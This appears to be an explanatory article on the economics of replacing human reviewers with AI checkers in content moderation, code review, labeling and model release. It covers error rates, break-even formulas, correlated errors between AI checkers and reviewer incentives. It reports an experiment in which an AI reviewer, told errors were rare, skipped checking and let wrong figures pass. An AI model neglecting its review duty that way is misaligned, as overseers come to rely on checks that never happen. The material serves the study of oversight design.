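# Economic pressure to automate human review in AI oversight

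## What human reviewers do and how their work is removed

In human review, a person examines an item and can change the decision about it. Companies that run online platforms, write software or build AI systems pay large numbers of people to judge posts that users have reported, read code changes, compare the answers of AI models and test new models before their public release. Large language models, programs that read and write text and follow written instructions, can now do much of this checking for less money per item. Organisations that use them have to decide how much human review to keep. The savings appear in the next quarter's accounts, but the errors that reviewers used to catch may take a long time to surface, so organisations face a standing temptation to cut review before the replacement is good enough.

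In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that over the next few years it would hand more content enforcement to AI systems and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). Language models have already taken over half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers, according to Financial Times reporting cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Informants told the newspaper that the main purpose of the shift was to help pay for Meta's AI investments, but Meta denies this.

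### Four items under review

*MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of bias in language models, includes a case about a post that twelve users have reported. The post describes an off-hand comment at a public meeting that several people there found uncomfortable, though none of them reported a specific threat. The rubric allows three verdicts: remove the post (for explicit violence, targeted harassment or incitement), keep it, or send it to a person. The researchers wrote the case so that the rubric would not determine the verdict. A human moderator who receives the case reads the post, weighs it against the policy and decides.

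Software companies review code in a similar way. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of an AI agent that changes a retry loop, the part of a program that tries again when a request fails. The reviewer sees the change as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. They have to work out whether the retries ever stop, whether cancelling still works, and whether two copies of the program could now both carry out the same action, such as charging a customer. The reviewer can then approve, reject or revise the change.

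Labeling means judging examples or model answers to produce data for training or evaluation. Suppose a labeler sees two model answers to the question of whether two common medicines are safe to take together. One is fluent and reassuring, while the other is clumsier but mentions a risk for people with kidney disease. The labeler marks one as better, and that choice becomes part of the training data for a later model. Users don't see the choice, but if labelers habitually prefer the reassuring answer, the later model will tend to give reassuring advice too.

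Finally, people review whole models before release. Testers red-team a model, which means deliberately searching it for harmful or unintended behaviour before others find it. Someone then reads the findings and decides whether to release the model, hold it back or add safeguards. Moderators have a written policy to apply, but nobody can list beforehand everything that might be wrong with a new model.

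Each of these items goes through a series of automated and human checks, called its oversight pipeline. An escaped error is a wrong decision that gets past every check and takes effect.

### How a model does the checking

An automated checker is a model that does a check a person did or could do. A language-model checker takes the policy text and the item as input and returns a verdict with some measure of confidence. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, built such a checker for the social network Bluesky. Their prompt instructs the model to act as an expert moderator, then gives about 3,000 words of policy (the categories, the reasons behind them and the detailed rules), followed by the text and images of one post. The model returns a category code and a confidence from 1 to 5. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with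 Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant in which the model gives a probability that the post breaks the policy, and the operator can choose the cut-off above which to act. The same arrangement works for checking a diff against its requirements, or two answers against a grading guide. Detailed rules in the policy roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged. Running Google's Gemini 3.5 over the 4,000 test posts cost between $26 and $49, or around a cent a post.

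A checker can go wrong in two directions. A false positive is an acceptable item that it flags, and a false negative is a violation that it misses. Majumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 Bluesky posts at random, and human annotators judged 2.7 percent of them unsafe. Applying the error rates they report for Gemini 3.5 to 27 unsafe posts in 1,000 gives approximately these counts:

| | Unsafe, by human judgment | Safe, by human judgment | Total |
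|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 18 (true positives) | 15 (false positives) | 33 |
| Left alone by the model | 9 (false negatives) | 958 (true negatives) | 967 |
| Total | 27 | 973 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, here 18 of 33, or 0.55. Recall is the share of violations that the checker flags, here 18 of 27, or 0.67. Accuracy is nearly useless when violations are this rare, because the model is right on 976 posts in 1,000 and a checker that flagged nothing would be right on 973. Bluesky's existing moderation system, which combines software and people, had perfect precision on the random posts but a recall of only 0.12.

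Precision is also the easier of the two measures to estimate, because somebody has to read only the flagged posts. Finding the nine misses requires reading the 967 posts that the model did not flag.

Published error rates depend on the denominator used. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so eight or nine in every hundred enforcement actions were mistaken. Meta's earlier *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a much lower error rate for one quarter of 2025, when the company wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content produced on the two platforms. The periods differ, but most of the gap comes from dividing by all content instead of removed content. Neither figure measures how many violations stayed up.

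### What a reviewer does besides deciding

The table covers only one of the things reviewers do, deciding cases. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list several roles for the person in an automated process, including correcting errors, adding resilience, justifying decisions, protecting dignity and carrying accountability. A slightly different division is more useful for the economics of review. A single reviewer may decide the case, measure the automated checker's errors, supply training labels, notice new kinds of failure, and be answerable to the people affected.

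Models are already strong at deciding. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes a company statement that Meta's newer AI systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10 percent more violations. Even if those figures are accurate, they measure only how well the systems decide.

Measurement requires a judgment that does not come from the checker. According to Facebook (2019), staff estimate prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating material, by labeling a sample of what people saw. To measure precision, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label a sample of the content the company acted on, sometimes with two people labeling each item and a third breaking ties. Labeling is slow, and the result depends on who does it. In the Bluesky study, the two annotators at first disagreed on 31 of the 1,000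 random posts, more than the number they finally judged unsafe. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025, and Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow. The company also plans to use AI in measuring prevalence, which may well make the figures steadier. But if the measuring model makes some of the same errors as the deciding model, those errors will not appear in the statistics, and *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cautions that even models from different families may share errors.

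When human reviewers decide cases, they also produce labels that can be used to train models. Meta trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' earlier decisions in appeals, according to heise online. A company that stops having people make these decisions can keep using the old ones for a while, but slang, policies and public views change. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that such changes make data sets outdated, even if they were accurate at first.

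There is more dispute about how well models can notice new kinds of failure. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues for human-driven moderation on the grounds that AI "can only look backward". This seems too strong as a general claim, since Meta credits one of its systems with finding 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The claim holds up better for a checker that must pick from a list of categories, because it has little room to report that the list is wrong. The Bluesky prompt did include a category for other unsafe content, but with the instruction to use it only as a last resort. A person comparing the two medical answers, by contrast, could tell a supervisor that both contain the same false statement, even though the form records only which is better.

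Being answerable for a decision means that somebody can explain it to the person it hurt, hear an objection and correct any mistake. According to Harrison Dupré, Meta employees told the Guardian that this has become much harder, even for users who know someone at the company. Meta responds that people can appeal.

Suppose a platform hands its whole queue of reported posts to a model. The next morning every post still gets a verdict, probably sooner than before. Nobody is drawing the samples needed to compute the error rate, so no increase shows up. The model still runs on last year's labels. If the comment at the public meeting contained a newly coined insult, the model marks it as harmless, and anyone who complains gets an automatic reply. All four functions of the human reviewers have lapsed, while the daily figures for volume and speed have improved.

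Automating ordinary cases does not have to remove people from the rest of the review process. Under the plan in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company's experts write the policies, train the models, measure performance and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, while AI takes on more of the ordinary cases. Whether Meta follows this plan in practice is disputed. Critics inside the company complained to the Financial Times of insufficient performance metrics, a charge Meta rejects.

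### Five changes that go by the name of automation

Full replacement means that no person examines the item. Meta has come close to this in reviewing its own product updates. Fortune (2025) reported that AI now evaluates their risks, a job human assessors used to do. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, accepted that some streamlining made sense but warned that pushing it too far would lower the quality of review.

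A more cautious organisation accepts the checker's high-confidence verdicts and sends the rest to a human reviewer. This saves more labour when the checker's wrong verdicts are mostly the low-confidence ones. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on audits of patient records. Two AI systems had almost the same accuracy without human review, 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To reach 76 percent, the first needed human review of 39.2 percent of cases and the second 29.6 percent, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 audits.

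The weak point is that the AI checker chooses which cases people see. According to *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a model can be most confident about the content people disagree on most, such as satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language, so this content never reaches reviewers. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a small study of AI in public services, likewise concludes that competent reviewers are not enough if the wrong outputs reach them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated review in the US food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60 percent of the errors it could detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target, while adding ordinary review of unflagged cases brought 25. Better flagging helps only up to a point, because the AI cannot detect some types of error.

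Reviewing a random sample avoids relying on the checker to select what people see. If people check the sampled items carefully to measure the pipeline's error rate, it is an audit sample. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends including cases that the model did not flag and hiding the model's verdict from the auditors. Audit sampling still measures errors well and provides some new labels, but it corrects only the errors in the sample. Kretschmer and colleagues add that rare outcomes are hard to find even in a representative sample, and that people may react too late. If one post in 10,000 is catastrophic, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a one in ten chance of containing one.

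Other organisations let the automated decision take effect and bring in a person afterwards, often only on appeal. Someone whose post was removed has a reason to appeal, but someone harmed by a post that stays up may never see it, and nobody appeals against a bad label in a training set. Appeals therefore bring up mostly false positives, and a model trained on appeal decisions learns from a skewed sample. In the case of the retry loop, an engineer may look at the code only after customers have paid twice.

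In nominal review, the procedure stays the same and a person still signs off, but that person rarely examines the item or changes the outcome. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes as a test that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. If the machine errs on 3 percent of items and the operator has approved a thousand verdicts in a row, about thirty errors have probably gone through with human approval. Inattention, for which there is separate evidence, is only one cause. Jarmak notes that the person may see too little, arrive too late or lack the authority to stop anything.

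Moving the work to cheaper human reviewers differs from all of these because a person still examines each item and can change the decision, although low pay, haste or unfamiliarity with the context may make their judgment worse. Companies did this long before language models could moderate content, and Meta's use of contractors in Kenya is a well-known case. In labeling, part of the market is now moving towards more expensive workers. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) cites the Economist's observation that advertisements for annotators with doctorates have become fairly common. Job losses alone do not show which change has taken place. More than 1,000 Kenyan annotators lost their work when Meta ended a large contract in February 2026, but the labeling could have gone to a model or another vendor, or stopped altogether.

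## When removing a human check pays

An organisation choosing between a person and a model for the same job needs to know whose mistakes cost more. If a model already does the job, the organisation has to decide whether a person should still check the result. In that case, a reviewer who is less accurate than the model overall can be worth keeping if they catch enough of its errors.

### Replacing the reviewer

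Suppose a person decides a share h of items wrongly, a model decides a share m wrongly, and each wrong decision costs L. Switching to the model adds (m − h) × L to the expected loss per item. It saves s, the difference between what the person and the model cost per item. The switch pays when

(m − h) × L < s

Suppose a reviewer costs $0.51 per item and errs on 3 percent of items, while a model costs $0.01 and errs on 4 percent. Switching to the model saves 50 cents per item in review costs. If an error costs $20, the extra errors add 20 cents per item in losses, so the switch pays. If an error costs $100, they add a dollar, so it does not. A cheaper model that errs less often than the person saves money whatever an error costs, provided that the two make equally serious errors. The cost of an error is an average, and a model that makes few mistakes may still make the disastrous ones.

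Dividing s by (m − h) gives the loss per error at which the decision changes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this the break-even defect cost and calculates it in minutes for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. The experiment gave consultants a task chosen to be just beyond what GPT-4 did well. Unaided consultants took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time, while those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. The tool saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred, so it saved time overall only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that trade-off.

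### Keeping a person behind the model

Now suppose the model decides first and a share r of its decisions is wrong. A reviewer catches a share k of those errors, and each review costs c. The review is worth its cost when

r × k × L > c

The break-even error rate, at which the review costs as much as the losses it prevents, is therefore c ÷ (k × L). In this example, again with illustrative figures, a review costs $0.50 and the person catches 60 percent of the remaining errors. An escaped error costs the firm $20 and society $100, including the firm's $20.

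| | Firm | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per escaped error | $20 | $100 |
| Break-even error rate | 4.2% | 0.83% |
| Losses one review prevents, if 2% of decisions are wrong | $0.24 | $1.20 |
| Net effect of removing the review, per item | $0.26 gain | $0.70 loss |

When the error rate is between 0.83 and 4.2 percent, removing the review saves the firm money but costs others more than the firm gains. With a 2 percent error rate and a million items a month, the firm saves $500,000 on reviewers and loses $240,000 to 12,000 additional errors, for a net gain of $260,000. Those errors cost everyone else $960,000. This can happen even when everyone at the firm is careful and knows the error rate.

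The catch rate in this formula refers to the errors the model has left, which may be harder to spot than the average error. Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) notes in deriving an equivalent rule. If the reviewer in the example did this to 1 percent of the model's correct decisions, the break-even rate would rise to 5.7 percent for the firm and 2.5 percent for society. The rule also implies that a single confidence threshold for sending items to people is generally wrong, because a mistake in one field of a document may cost far more than one in another. The 50 cents also exclude the cost of keeping reviewers motivated when they rarely find anything.

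### Inspect everything or inspect nothing

Factories faced the same decision before AI. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (SPC for Excel, 2005) summarises an all-or-none rule for incoming parts from *Out of the Crisis*, a book by the American statistician W. Edwards Deming. Under the rule, a factory calculates a break-even rate by dividing the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a product that contains a defective one. It inspects no parts if the share of defective parts is below that rate, and all of them if the share is above it. One maker of television sets spent 30 cents testing each circuit, although a bad circuit cost $30 to repair and only 15 in 100,000 were bad. The break-even rate was 1 percent, so testing wasted nearly 30 cents a circuit, or almost $18 on a set with 60 circuits. A department store could check a transaction for 25 cents and paid $500 to correct a mistake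 later. One transaction in a thousand was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store did best by checking every one.

The rule is to review every item or none because the costs are linear. If a firm reviews a share x of its items with a perfect inspector, its cost per item is x × c + (1 − x) × r × L. Each additional review adds c, the cost of the review, and removes r × L, the expected loss from leaving that item unreviewed, however many items the firm has already reviewed. The firm therefore minimizes its cost by reviewing every item if c is less than r × L and no items if c is greater.

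Deming's assumptions suit a factory better than an oversight pipeline. A factory's final test catches every product that contains a defective part, so the factory finds out about each defect and pays for it. An oversight pipeline has no such test, so the firm never finds out about or pays for many of the errors that get through.

Deming also assumed that the defect rate is known and stable. Suppose the firm in the earlier example thinks the model's error rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 7 percent. The average is 3.75 percent, which is below the firm's break-even rate, so under the formula it should not review. If the true rate is 7 percent, the firm then loses 34 cents on every item and never finds out. A careful check of 300 random items would find about 21 errors if the rate is 7 percent, and one or two if it is 0.5 percent. On any large volume, sampling first and then deciding is better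 than both of Deming's options, because review also provides information about the error rate, which the formula leaves out.

If the error rate can drift, the problem is permanent. A firm that measured 0.5 percent last year and then stopped sampling will not notice a rise to 7 percent. Deming's rule allows for this. Even under "no inspection", the factory inspects enough parts to know that the supplier's process is still stable. In 1985, the engineer Papadakis compared the rule with manufacturing cases and found that it matched practice, but several of the processes never became good enough to stop full inspection. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) describes when to return to full inspection. If a supplier with three defects per million parts delivers a defective part, the buyer should suspect that something has changed and inspect every part until the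 supplier has fixed the problem.

A small sample with no errors is weak evidence that a model's error rate is low. Lijo uses a standard statistical rule in which the auditor divides three by the highest acceptable error rate to get the approximate number of items to check. If all of them are correct, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below that limit. This takes roughly 70 items for the firm's break-even rate of 4.2 percent and roughly 360 for society's 0.83 percent. A model with a true error rate of 0.5 percent meets the stricter limit but would get through 360 audits without an error only about one time in six, so an auditor will usually need a larger sample that allows for a few errors. Even several thousand careful audits would cost little compared with a review bill of $500,000 a month, which makes it hard to defend dropping review without first measuring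 the error rate.

The rule applies to how many items to check, not to how thoroughly to check each one. Lijo had an AI reviewer check one-page financial briefs containing nine figures, some with a single planted error. Looking up one figure caught 32 percent of the errors, three lookups caught 48 percent, and nine caught all of them. The first lookup caught many more errors than the average one, so a quick look can beat both a full check and none. The reviewer was told the true error rate and the costs, but in 96 percent of reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine figures, and it switched between the two near the error rate at which a full check broke even.

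Lijo also calculates how long a reviewer should search when each further minute finds fewer errors. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten and missing it wastes ten hours, checking is worthwhile only when more than 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, a reviewer who knows the error rate and chooses the best checking time still leaves errors in 0.85 percent of drafts. A better model shortens the checking but doesn't improve the final quality until its error rate falls below that threshold. The exact result depends on the assumed search pattern.

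### What moves the break-even rate

Waiting for a reviewer also costs money. If the delay costs 30 cents per item, the firm's break-even rate rises from 4.2 to 6.7 percent. Where users bear that cost, society's break-even rate also rises, here to 1.3 percent, so a firm that cites delay as a reason to review less may be right.

Growing volume affects whether removing a human check pays mainly by lowering the catch rate. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites this case and models a review workload that grows by a percentage each year while hiring adds a fixed number of people. In the model, the workload eventually exceeds capacity. If the workload grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the staff once, with no other hiring,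 delays that point by only 2.6 years. Naito has not fitted the model to data, and it applies to institutions that take submissions from anyone, such as patent offices, courts and journals.

Some evidence suggests that overloaded reviewers check less carefully. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, of lower average validity. If haste cuts the catch rate in the worked example from 60 to 30 percent, both break-even rates double. The firm may then correctly calculate that its review is not worth the money, even though it would have been worth keeping with enough staff.

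A manager who has to cut this year's spending counts the review's full 50 cents, but the losses may fall on the legal department or on next year's accounts. If only a quarter of the firm's $20 loss reaches the manager's own budget, the manager's break-even rate is almost 17 percent. Competition adds to the pressure to drop the review, because a rival without one can charge up to 50 cents less per item, and customers who cannot observe error rates will see only the lower price.

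Liability and reputation give the firm more reason to keep the check because they raise its loss per error. If the firm had to pay the full $100, its break-even rate would equal society's. Baudin argues that damage to reputation makes up most of the cost of letting a defect through, though the damage is hard to quantify. It also depends on outsiders discovering the error and tracing it to the firm.

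The American food-assistance programme SNAP shows how a change in liability creates demand for review. Until now the federal government has paid for all benefits, including those paid by mistake. Under a law passed in 2025, states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more will have to pay at least 5 percent of their benefit costs from October 2027. Some could owe hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more. According to *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, states are responding with better training, newer computer systems and checks by experienced staff before payment. But some have also considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme, so higher liability does not always lead to more checking.

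### Falling automation costs and slow verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this conflict between private and social costs into a model of the whole economy. Each task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. It also has a cost to verify, which they write as

expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

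A compiler reveals a programming error in milliseconds, whereas an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. An experienced person can often foresee the outcome sooner, but people gain experience slowly and the best experts are expensive. Firms automate a task when the machine is cheaper than human labour, and they verify the result when that costs less than they budgeted for it. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall in what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone".

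Firms deploy AI in that zone anyway, and the harm spills over onto others. In the model, the spillover equals the volume of AI work, times the share nobody verifies, times how far the AI departs from what people intended. If a firm uses AI for 1,000 units of work, people verify 600 of them, and the departure is 10 percent, the spillover is 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 40 units. If the firm doubles its AI work and people still verify only 600 units, the spillover more than triples, to 140 units.

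Each firm chooses the verification budget that minimises its own spending plus its liability for the spillover. A firm that faces no liability spends the minimum. Deploying without verification is then rational for the firm, just as dropping the review at a 2 percent error rate was in the worked example. Firms also underinvest because verification produces tools and knowledge that their competitors can use. In the long run, on this account, automation also reduces the supply of verifiers, because juniors no longer get the practice they need to become experts. MIT Sloan reports Catalini's view that calls to restrict AI to assisting people are unlikely to withstand the competitive pressure to deploy it.

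The incentive part of this argument is sound and needs few assumptions, but the prediction that the gap will keep widening needs more. Catalini and colleagues do not estimate their cost curves from data, and the gap widens largely because they let computing power grow without limit while tying verification to human experience. Their formula also makes verification expensive whenever the outcome takes a long time to appear, because it counts the time the verifier remains responsible. Yet a reviewer can compare a figure with its source in minutes, even if the harm from a wrong figure would take years to surface. Catalini and colleagues recognise such cases, including mathematical proofs, and expect better tools to lower the cost of verification. Whether the gap keeps widening therefore depends partly on how much checking costs in practice and how fast tools reduce that cost.

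### What checking costs in practice

On complex professional work, checking takes up a large part of the time that AI could save. Lijo reanalysed figures from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks. An expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt, while GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. Even if every draft were perfect, an expert who reviewed them all would work at most 3.6 times as fast as before. Instant drafts would raise that limit only to 3.7 times. Dropping the review removes the limit, so the temptation to drop it grows as models get faster.

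The time needed to verify AI output is not fixed, because tools can reduce it. In *U-Lens* (2026), people checked long AI-written answers with a tool that helped them decide which statements to verify. They took 22.3 minutes per task, compared with 28.8 when they saw only cues about the model's confidence, and the time per check fell from 3.52 to 2.65 minutes. But this gain is modest compared with rapid growth in volume. In Naito's model, a one-off cut of 25 percent in reviewers' workload offsets about a year of growth if the workload grows by 30 percent annually and capacity stays the same.

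Larger savings may come from telling reviewers where to look. The SNAP simulation compared two ways of choosing what staff should check before payment. A statistical risk score identifies suspicious cases, but staff must still search for the error. An AI flag points to a specific discrepancy. The simulation assumed that, with risk scores alone, checking one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. It assumed that staff can check an AI flag in five minutes and, if the error is real, correct it 80 percent of the time. Under these assumptions, review based on risk scores alone costs about seven times as much as review that combines the scores with AI flags. No agency has shown that AI can flag SNAP errors this well, but the result illustrates how AI can strengthen the case for human review by making each review cheaper and more productive.

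*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much of a model's output people still have to check. It tested models from four families on six document tasks from financial services, such as extracting a fund's terms or reconciling a balance. Each model did the tasks in three ways: with no added steps, with citations and a stated confidence, and with both of those plus a check of its own output. Of the 72 combinations, 57 could get a whole case right in a single run, which is what a buyer sees in a demonstration. Only 32 met a production standard of 99 percent accuracy, consistent answers, genuine citations and a useful confidence signal.

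Ahuja then calculated how much of the output people would need to review to keep the remaining errors to 1 percent. They would need to review all of the plain version's output, since nothing in it showed them where to start. Citations and stated confidence reduced the share to 49 percent. Self-checking reduced it to 44 percent but took 2.3 times as long as the plain version, with no detectable gain in accuracy. Ahuja singles out the self-checking version for breaking the error limit, but there is little evidence that it did worse, because it stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 tests and the version without self-checking did so in 17. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones, so real work would probably need more review.

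The plain version got 3.8 percent of its answers wrong. Under the worked example's illustrative costs, this error rate is just below the firm's break-even rate and far above society's. A firm minimising its own costs would therefore review nothing, while a firm committed to Ahuja's 1 percent limit would review everything.

### When AI checks AI

If human checking is expensive, a firm can have a second AI model do it. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence. The recorded cost of verification falls sharply and more work counts as verified, but errors both models share go undetected. In their equations, AI checking makes the system drift from human intentions much faster, by a factor they assume rather than estimate.

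A second checker helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. If each misses 40 percent of errors, 16 percent get past both when their misses are independent, but 40 percent do when they miss the same errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that code review by related models comes close to the second case when there is no separate specification, because the reviewer then has nothing to check the code against except the code itself.

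Experimental results fall somewhere in between. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that same model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 percent. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come more from using a better reviewer than from using a different one. Song also lacks the raw output from the same-model reviews. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judging wrong answers to questions about medical images were more likely to accept their own, even without knowing which model had written them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) advises against relying on current models to screen research papers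 but suggests that a mixture of models may do better than a single model.

Catalini and colleagues are right that models share errors, but a second model still catches some that the first one missed. A firm that multiplies the two miss rates as though they were independent underestimates how many errors both models will miss. Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. Song cites work by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 language models, in which larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

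Checking against an outside source helps an AI reviewer catch errors. In Lijo's experiment, a smaller model from the reviewer's own developer, Anthropic, wrote the drafts, and the reviewer could look up each figure in the companies' official filings. In the trials that tested trust, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line exposing the error. Because Lijo planted the errors, this does not rule out that the reviewer tends to overlook mistakes that such models make naturally.

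In the same trials, telling the reviewer that errors were rare also produced false confidence. When 30 percent of the drafts contained an error and the reviewer knew that rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3 percent, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the time values in the reviewer's instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. Lijo then added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the 3 percent figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

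## Review that survives in name only

In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer looked up almost nothing once it believed that errors were rare. Human reviewers have the same reason to stop checking, because every item takes effort to check and few contain an error worth catching. A firm that improves its model and keeps its reviewers may therefore go on paying for review while the reviewers approve the output with little checking. Many firms face this risk. A study of 86 deployed AI systems by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), found that 74 percent rely mainly on people to evaluate the output.

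### Why a better model makes attention more expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. A firm can find out whether an item was right but can't see how hard the reviewer looked, so it pays for results. When the model is nearly always right, the firm learns very little about the reviewer from those results. As the model improves, the firm has to pay more to keep the reviewer attentive. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational firm may respond by delaying the better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable model that keeps people engaged. It may do any of these even where a good model with an attentive reviewer would have served it best.

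In a related earlier model by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, improving an AI can hurt a firm if employees respond with less effort (Stanford HAI, *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, 2020). The firm can even benefit from leaving a decision with a person who decides worse than the AI, because having the authority keeps that person attentive.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives the most general version of the pay problem. The AI model gives a wrong answer with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs them c(e), and catches a wrong answer with probability q(e). A reviewer who makes no effort passes on the model's answer. The final answer is wrong only if the model errs and the reviewer misses the error, so it is right with probability 1 − p × (1 − q(e)).

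Suppose that the chance of catching an error equals the effort, so q(e) = e, and that effort costs e²/2. The firm pays a reward R for every correct item. The reviewer's expected payoff per item is then

R × (1 − p + p × e) − e²/2

Extra effort raises the expected reward at the rate R × p and the reviewer's cost at the rate e, so a rational reviewer stops at e = R × p. To get an effort of 0.5, the firm must set R at 0.5 ÷ p, which is 5 when the model errs on 10 percent of items, 50 at 1 percent and 500 at 0.1 percent. Nearly all of this money rewards the reviewer for items the model got right anyway. At an error rate of 1 percent, the firm pays about 49.75 per item for effort that costs the reviewer 0.125 and catches one error per 200 items.

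Yin and colleagues generalize this example. They prove that if pay rises linearly with the number of correct items and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Checking only a random subset of the reviewer's items doesn't help, because the model got most of those items right too. A second theorem covers every pay rule that depends only on accuracy, including bonuses for a high overall score and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. The payment still grows without limit as the error rate p approaches zero, but the guaranteed growth is much slower. For a reviewer indifferent to risk, it follows the logarithm of 1/p, which triples as the error rate falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, while 1/p rises a hundredfold.

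Both theorems assume that the firm can't fine anyone. With p at 0.1 percent, fining the reviewer in the example 500 for each escaped error would create the same incentive as the reward of 500, at an expected 0.25 per item. But a reviewer who earns cents per item can't pay such a fine.

The divergence also depends on judging the reviewer over a fixed number of items. At the same error rate, a bonus of about 824 for each error-free batch of 1,000 items would sustain an effort of 0.5 at a cost of roughly 0.50 per item, and the firm could lengthen the batch as the model improved. But the firm would have to know that all 1,000 items were right, and if it could find that out cheaply, it would not need the reviewer. A reviewer who worked exactly as hard as the firm wanted would also lose the bonus on about four batches in ten.

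### Paying reviewers to find planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose a different solution, in which the firm plants errors. On a random share ρ of the items, the firm replaces the model's answer with one it knows is wrong, and it pays the reviewer a bonus b for each planted error they catch. The paper's term for these items is sentinel tasks, and they are the same as the seeded errors used in ordinary quality control. The reward for effort now depends on how often the firm plants errors instead of how often the model makes them.

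In the example, the reviewer's best effort becomes ρ × b, the share of items with seeded errors times the bonus for each one caught. If the firm seeds errors in 5 percent of items and pays a bonus of 10, effort is again 0.5. The reviewer catches half of the seeded errors, so the expected bonus cost is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10, or 0.25 per item, however good the model is. The firm also pays a basic wage and the cost of preparing the seeded items.

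| Model's error rate | Reward per correct item | Expected reward paid per item | Expected bonus per item with seeded errors | Bonuses paid per genuine error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 0.25 | 53 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 0.25 | 526 |

Seeded errors let a firm afford the bonuses that keep a reviewer attentive, but they don't make genuine errors more common. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the reviewer finds one genuine error in about 2,100 items, and the firm pays 526 in bonuses over those items. The break-even rule still applies, so the review is worth having only if an escaped error costs more than 526.

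The scheme works only if reviewers cannot recognise the seeded items without doing the work. If planted errors look different from real ones, reviewers can collect the bonuses and approve everything else unchecked. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to produce planted errors. The firm can alter correct answers, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce mistakes the model would never make. Or it can reuse real mistakes that people corrected in the past. These are much harder to recognise as planted, but the firm needs a stock of them, and the model makes fewer new ones as it improves.

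The scheme also assumes that reviewers know the seeding rate and respond to it as rational earners would. In tests, it cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80 percent on survey data and about 70 percent on protein data. The workers in those tests were simulated, so the results are evidence about the statistics but not about how people behave.

### Salaried workers and professional recruiters

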